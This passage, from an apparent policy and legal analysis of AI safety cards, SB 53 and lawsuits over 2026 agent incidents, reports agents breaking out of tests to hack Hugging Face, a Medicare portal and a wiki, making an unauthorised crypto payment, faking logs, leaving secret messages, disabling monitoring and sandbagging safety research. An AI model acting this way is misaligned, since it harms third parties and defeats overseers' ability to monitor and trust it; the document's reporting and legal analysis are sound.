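Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote that the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode, then called Encode Justice, had sponsored the bill, so he had a stake in how the law worked. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

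OpenAI's defence raises three questions under SB 53. The first is whether OpenAI failed to follow its framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and an honest misreading would not automatically excuse the company, because the good-faith exception applies only to the ban on false statements. The second is whether OpenAI misled anyone by claiming to comply. Here the exception could well protect it, if its reading was reasonable. The third is whether the sentence in the card changed the framework or only explained what it had always meant. If it changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification. Otherwise, it had nothing more to publish.

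The Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing. A company that finds an ambiguity in its safety rules can fix them before a release, and a card issued on release day is a poor place to settle whether the release was allowed. Whether OpenAI broke the law is harder to judge, because it depends on the framework's exact wording and on an ability that nobody can measure well.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

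Future disputes may be more complicated because OpenAI has since covered its legal duties in the separate Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI could argue that a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework is voluntary and that the state can't enforce it. The state could answer that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the document's title.

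### Enforcement in December 2026

California is preparing to enforce its AI laws more actively. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and on September 29 his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

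California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The two claims that IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes rest on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws are older and broader than SB 53, though both allegations sound like violations of it.

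Those laws give the state more options than SB 53 does. SB 53's only remedy for a broken framework is a fine, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also doesn't have to tie each misleading statement to a catastrophic risk. Each fine is smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But the suit names two OpenAI entities and OpenAI has a very large number of users, so the total could be far higher, depending on how the court counts violations.

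OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had cooperated and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the much larger European fines would not apply in these cases.

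The US government has chosen to review AI models privately before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Customers learn almost nothing from this process, though the government may learn a good deal.

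Congress could replace the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require model cards, risk frameworks and independent audits under one national standard, according to the National Law Review.

### Arguments for and against disclosure laws

The main case for SB 53 is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. They risk locking in bad rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that disclosure eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the precautions and publish their reasons, and the state checks their claims.

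*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, reaches a similar view, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of safety cards supports this. If a 2025 law had listed compulsory tests, it might well have included the standard refusal test that OpenAI soon found too easy to be useful, and it would probably have left out agents that work through a long series of tasks.

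The evidence from SB 53's first year is mixed. The Midas Project could make its case about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a card, though it had been publishing such documents before any law required them. But the state alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office of more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing. That figure came out during the office's investigation of OpenAI, not in a transparency report. The office also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Ziosi accepts that California needs better reporting of serious incidents and more capacity to evaluate models.

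Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly rules from a few large states will hold back AI development across the country. The cost argument is weak against SB 53, which mostly requires rich companies to summarise work they already do. Anthropic, one of the companies it covers, supported the bill. The argument gets stronger as states add their own deadlines, fees and filing systems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts too, but it finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which should limit the differences between state laws.

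Others think the laws do too little. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. That description is fair, since a developer can report that its model is extremely dangerous and still release it if its framework allows it.

Making a safety framework enforceable also gives the developer that writes it a reason to keep it vague. California's law does little to prevent this because it sets no minimum level of detail. New York's law may do better because it requires developers to describe their safety practices in detail and lets a new office add further rules.

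## Disclosure after incidents

A safety card describes how a developer expects an AI system to behave, while an incident report describes what a system did on a particular occasion. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that their agents had got into other organisations' systems, mostly during training or testing. OpenAI's cases are the best documented, and they became public anywhere from a few days to several months after they happened.

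| OpenAI incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | About July 10–13 | July 20, though some staff saw early signs in late May | Hugging Face reported a breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents were responsible |
| Medicare portal in Australia | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | The prime minister announced it on September 24 |
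| German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters reported it on September 4 |
| Unauthorised cryptocurrency payment | June 26 | September | OpenAI published a report in mid-October |

### Who found out, and from whom

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that it did not yet know whose system it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the staff connected them to Hugging Face the next day. The New York Times gave a different account. Martin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging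 Face told it weeks later. OpenAI's version fits the other evidence better, since only about a week passed between the breach and the alert, and KQED also reported that OpenAI made the connection.

But OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal system, and also found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and the breach followed within days. OpenAI mentioned none of this in its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) but included it in the fuller account it had promised, which it published on August 26.

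The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside report the same day. Mission Local notes that OpenAI limited their review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and that the groups agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May.

OpenAI took weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its internal agents, while researching medical spending, had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching through billions of training and test runs. The company took another four weeks to email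 Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government was responsible for some of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The harm was small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

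OpenAI disclosed the German case only after others had. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the episode a day after the researchers published. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known about it for weeks.

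Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is a reasonable answer for a researcher looking for new kinds of misbehaviour, but a poor one for the owner of the wiki or anyone trying to find out how often agents do this. The posts also began about two months before the Hugging Face breach, so they were relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen it.

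Within days, outsiders had found more affected sites. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and that these requests had written one user's access key into a log anyone could read.

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. On September 9 it reported a fourth case, according to The Standard.

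On September 16, OpenAI published a reporting framework along with its first six reports. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that the list had grown to 19 cases by October 16, most from May or June. The four latest additions all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

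OpenAI took so long to notice these cases that publishing faster would not have helped much. It has since extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which should help it notice incidents sooner. In the most recent case on the list, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on October 6, and the incident was public within ten days.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

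SB 53's 15-day duty to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

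The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the model does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Nobody died or was injured, and the breach happened during a test, so only the fourth category could have applied.

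Arnold and Llerena (2026) were less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI in July. They examined each condition of the fourth category. They thought the breach arguably fell outside the exception for evaluations, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They found deception harder to judge, because nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents tried to hide their actions. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused no injuries and little financial loss.

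Some of the missing evidence came out 16 days after the hearing. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings make deception much easier to argue. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that its models' abilities now made loss-of-control incidents possible. That supports the argument for a material increase in the risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, but does not prove it. Snow's answer was reasonable on August 10 but looked weaker by the end of the month.

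A more basic flaw in the definition is that a company has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this sort of information. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, and would let companies report less urgent events periodically. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition, so the same uncertainty will apply there.

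A mandatory report might also have added little. The laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, and in California the report goes to the state, not to the public. OpenAI voluntarily published far more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### Other duties to report

No federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, CNA explains, but some broader laws could apply. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. In September OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to sell shares to the public, so the rule probably did not cover them over the summer. Once they are listed, disclosure will still depend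 on harm to investors, so the rule might not cover an agent that fills someone else's wiki with messages, since that may well cost its developer nothing.

All 50 states have laws requiring companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Those laws would not cover a breach that exposed only test answers or aggregate health statistics. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell anyone. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its safeguards, but that power does not create a general duty to report.

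The European code has a similar gap. Its serious-incident reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not the public, and the German case doesn't fit neatly into any of its categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### What the cards had said

Anthropic had given the clearest warnings. Before the July disclosures, METR compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which agents had misbehaved. It includes 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them for Mythos Preview, seven for Opus 4.7 and one for Opus 4.6. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes that most of the incidents it took from public documents happened in real use. Readers of those cards could have learned that Claude models sometimes overstepped their instructions, but not that they would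 break into three companies.

The main model behind the Hugging Face breach had no safety card, because developers write cards for products and this model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, did have a card. But OpenAI ran it in the test without the safeguards that customers get, so even an accurate card for the product would have described a different system. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the computer systems around it, and found that the attack rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions.

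This is a fair defence of the card, but not of how OpenAI ran the test. It also shows how much a product card leaves out. The people at risk were not OpenAI's customers, so Hugging Face could not have protected itself by choosing a different AI supplier.

There is no sign that OpenAI corrected Sol's card because of the breach, although it did add a prompt-injection result in August. The lessons went into later cards instead. In September, the Astra card included Sol's poor results on the test with a planted shortcut. By November, the GPT-6.2 card had a section on how OpenAI uses its models internally and described stronger security against unauthorised behaviour by the models, according to thezvi.

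Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc, and that it had often held findings back to collate them or to include them in the card for a new model. Waiting for a new card is convenient for the developer, but it makes the timing of disclosure depend on the product schedule. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI said that it needed standards for sharing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models".

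An incident report can also change how readers should interpret an existing card. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's November report that Astra worked less effectively on tasks it took to be safety research. On otherwise matched coding tasks, the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities work. An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic and suggested that Astra may find such tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly.

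In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. This adds to the doubt about the Astra card's replay of staff coding tasks, which relied on the same kind of written reasoning to identify misbehaviour.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53. The company had opposed the state's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks on August 3.

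Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a different request from OpenAI, for a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation and for stronger security. The wording does not mention publishing what the monitoring finds. The request is also limited to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face breach and perhaps the Medicare one, but not the German wiki, which OpenAI already knew about or was about to learn of. On September 9 OpenAI went further and urged Congress to adopt incident-reporting rules for the most advanced systems.

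Critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing down. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

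The objection that such rules protect large companies from smaller rivals predates OpenAI's request. Kahn and Forlini (2026) recall in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" in this way. The objection has some force against compulsory monitoring, which is expensive, but much less against incident reporting, because a short report costs very little. A start-up whose agent has broken into another company also has a weak case for an exemption.

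### What voluntary reports add

Without voluntary disclosure, the public would know much less. Hugging Face had not identified its attacker when it published, and the cryptocurrency payment might never have become public. OpenAI's framework also covers far more than SB 53. It includes incidents at any stage from development to deployment, even if they harm no one and are not part of a pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*, called the process internal and voluntary but a step in the right direction, and hoped other developers would copy it.

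OpenAI still chooses which incidents to include in its public reports. It described the first six reports as an initial set, not a full account, and it has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, as Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes. Its public list had 19 cases in mid-October, while California alleges that OpenAI privately reported more than 80 losses of control. Outsiders cannot check which cases OpenAI left out, but the gap does not prove that it hid serious ones, because the two counts may use different definitions.

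The long list also does not show that OpenAI's agents are worse than anyone else's. In July, KQED pointed out that Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers could have had such incidents without disclosing them. Arnold and Llerena add that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Compulsory reports, even short ones, would reduce this disadvantage.

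## How a card affects legal liability

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it used some of the company's own disclosures as evidence. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta noted in the complaint that OpenAI had reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had used a disclosure to defend itself against a watchdog's accusation that it had broken SB 53. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed OpenAI's full testing process, "as detailed in the publicly released system card".

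A sentence in a safety card can help either side in a lawsuit, depending on the kind of claim. No court has publicly ruled on whether an AI agent's safety card misled anyone, warned anyone or formed part of a contract.

### Deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

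Two earlier FTC cases, neither of which led to a fine, show how this works for claims about AI. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The scanners had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at a school. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text because its model was trained mainly on academic writing.

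Workado is the closer parallel to a safety card, because a test result can be accurate for one use and misleading for another. A company that quoted Astra's prompt-injection results to sell its own agent, which uses a different scaffold, could mislead customers in the same way. A developer can protect itself by stating what a test left out, as OpenAI did when it wrote that its injection results for ChatGPT agent covered only the model. But the FTC does not let a company correct a misleading advertisement where customers are unlikely to look, and most won't look in a long PDF.

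Florida's case against OpenAI could depend on that distinction. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the launch announcement for ChatGPT agent, in which OpenAI wrote that people could use it to "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries". The state also objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI could answer that it published the agent's error rates on the day of the launch. That is a good answer to a business that compares agents professionally, but a weak one to someone who wanted to book a holiday and had only seen an advertisement.

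Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer protection law, among other laws. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, the state asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety or failing to warn that it is unsafe (WLRN, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

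Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. They mostly allege harm to children and other vulnerable users, but they also allege that OpenAI misled people into believing it had tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. California's suit is more directly about agents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

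The potential penalties are large because states can count violations in the thousands. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (2026). At the state's maximum of $5,000 each, the total was $375 million. The same count at California's $2,500 per violation would cost each OpenAI defendant $187.5 million, far more than the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53.

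The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, but it has not accused either company of anything. The subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents and safeguards, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A customer can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the FTC Act.

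### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this caused the harm. A card is useful evidence of what the company knew. In OpenAI's tests of Operator without safeguards, the agent set a medication reminder for the wrong date. If a later agent did the same and someone became ill, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable. But OpenAI could use the same card to show that it had looked for such errors, added a safeguard and published the results, as a reasonable company would.

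Cards may also influence what courts expect of other developers. Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry didn't supply them. By the same reasoning, the makers of the 26 agents without cards in the AI Agent Index couldn't excuse themselves by pointing out that most agents have none. A plaintiff could also ask why a developer tested each attack once when its competitors allowed 15 attempts.

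Under strict product liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective, for example because of its design or because it lacked an adequate warning, but not that the maker was careless. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a wrongful-death case, alleges defective design and inadequate warning under both strict liability and negligence, and adds a claim of unfair competition.

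A card is usually a poor warning because the person at risk won't have read it. It might work for a bank whose engineers study it before buying an agent, but it couldn't have worked for Hugging Face, which wasn't using the agents that attacked it. Even a warning that people do read may not excuse a dangerous design if the developer could easily have made it safer.

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, accusing OpenAI of distributing a defective product and failing to warn of known dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's argument that Adam Raine misused the product and broke its terms of service.

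Later plaintiffs have put more weight on safety testing. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing for GPT-4o into a week. Florida makes a similar allegation about the shortened testing. If a court found this to be true, a card that described the testing as thorough would make OpenAI's position worse. The Lines complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", which OpenAI published voluntarily when it explained what had gone wrong with an update.

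A San Francisco court is now handling 12 of these cases together, including *Raine*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October. No verdict in any of these suits is public. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss a related federal suit about a man who killed his mother and himself, but decided only that it could continue alongside a separate suit over the mother's death, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

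Strict liability doesn't normally apply to services, so a basic question is whether ChatGPT is a product. Raine's parents call it an "AI product" in their *First Amended Complaint*. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

The closest ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about another company's chatbot. In May 2025 the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the case later settled. Lawyers have reason to disagree about what the ruling decided. The National Law Review writes that the judge found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* writes that the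 question stayed open.

Plaintiffs have had more success against social media companies. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube were liable for harm to a young user, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her, regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects to overturn the verdict on appeal. The judge's reasoning would help people who sue over an agent's permissions or missing confirmations, but no appeals court has yet applied it to AI.

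The ChatGPT cases are mostly about deaths and psychological injury, while an agent is more likely to waste someone's money or send the wrong email. American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence and product liability cases. In December 2025, for example, a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires a physical injury for product liability, according to Mondaq's article on generative AI. A claim over an agent's unwanted purchase, such as a box of eggs, would probably fail for the same reason.

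### What customers agree to

Someone who has lost only money will usually have to rely on a contract, which is the terms of service rather than the card. OpenAI reported in the ChatGPT agent card that the agent asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions in its test. In its American terms of use that year, OpenAI provided its services "as is" and capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. For someone on a $20 monthly plan, the cap is at most $240.

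Users of ChatGPT also agree not to rely on its output as "a sole source of truth or factual information", a clause OpenAI cited in its answer to Raine's parents. The clause makes some sense for a chatbot, because a person can check an answer before acting on it, but much less for an agent that has already placed an order. Some retailers, such as Target, address responsibility more directly by making the customer responsible for the agent's purchases.

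A customer could argue that a specific figure in a card was a warranty. Under American sales law, a factual statement about goods can become a binding promise if it is part of the basis of the sale. But it is unclear how far those rules apply to online software, and companies often include a clause saying that the written terms are the whole agreement. The customer would also struggle to show that a past test result was a promise about future performance. A large business can avoid the argument by getting the important figures into its contract. Consumers can't negotiate their contracts, but courts sometimes refuse to enforce a liability cap, especially when the company was grossly negligent or dishonest.

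*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small but encouraging case for consumers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare later. The correct rule, on another page of the airline's website, did not allow this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

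The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. That would make it hard for a retailer to argue that a shopper should have looked up its agent's error rate in a separate document. But the tribunal decides small claims, and its decisions don't bind courts. It also based its ruling on negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information), and an agent that buys the wrong thing hasn't necessarily told the customer anything false.

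### Statements to investors

OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives investors a reason to read safety cards. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement that mattered to them. They have to show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. Courts can presume reliance for widely traded shares.

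Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over a company's vague praise of itself. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit by shareholders of the insurer Cigna over its statements on integrity and its compliance procedures, finding the statements too general for an investor to rely on. Specific statements are riskier. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the mining company Vale in 2022 for misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly in its sustainability reports. One of the dams had collapsed in Brazil in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale settled for $55.9 million. Like safety cards, sustainability reports have many readers who aren't investors, but that didn't protect Vale from the suit.

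Under this standard, OpenAI takes little legal risk when it claims that Astra is "better aligned" than Sol. It takes more risk when it reports that none of 16,600 attacks on Dots succeeded, because someone could check that claim against its records. Securities law therefore most clearly penalises errors in the checkable statements that are most useful to readers.

Opinions fall in between. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. This could matter for Anthropic. It wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it believed the model had not doubled the pace of its AI progress, then stated in its share-offering document a day later that it had met that threshold. Anthropic can reasonably answer that the second statement was about future models,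 but an investor who had read only the card might ask why it didn't mention them.

The rules for the offering document are stricter. Investors who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a material error in that document without proving that anyone intended to mislead them. A card isn't normally part of the document, but a company that copies a claim from a card into it takes on the stricter liability for that claim. Securities law protects only investors, so it wouldn't compensate the owner of a website that an agent had damaged.

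### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has settled several questions that are still open in the United States. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including cloud services and AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. The main test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. For AI, a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

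A card can help a claimant obtain better evidence. According to WH Partners' *Defective By Design* (2026), a court can order a company to disclose relevant documents once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, and it can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. A published failure rate might well be enough, and the claimant could then ask for the full test records.

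The court presumes that a product is defective in three situations, though the company can try to prove otherwise:

- the company fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctions in normal or foreseeable use

The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help claimants in cases involving agents, since few customers can explain why a model did something.

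Developers get less protection from their own documents in the EU than in the United States. Under the Directive, a company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so a cap like OpenAI's $240 would have no effect on such a claim. According to the Directive's introductory text, a company also can't avoid liability just by listing every possible side effect. A card may also remove a defence. In most EU countries, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it can't credibly argue this about a failure it reported in its own card.

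However, the Directive covers only some kinds of damage. These include death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial losses don't count. The Directive would not cover the egg purchase or help a business whose agent leaked its customer records.

Agents already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. That exception could soon matter a great deal because developers update agents often. Countries have to write the Directive into national law, and as of June 2026 only Hungary had done so. Ireland had still not published a draft as of December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive*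 (2026).

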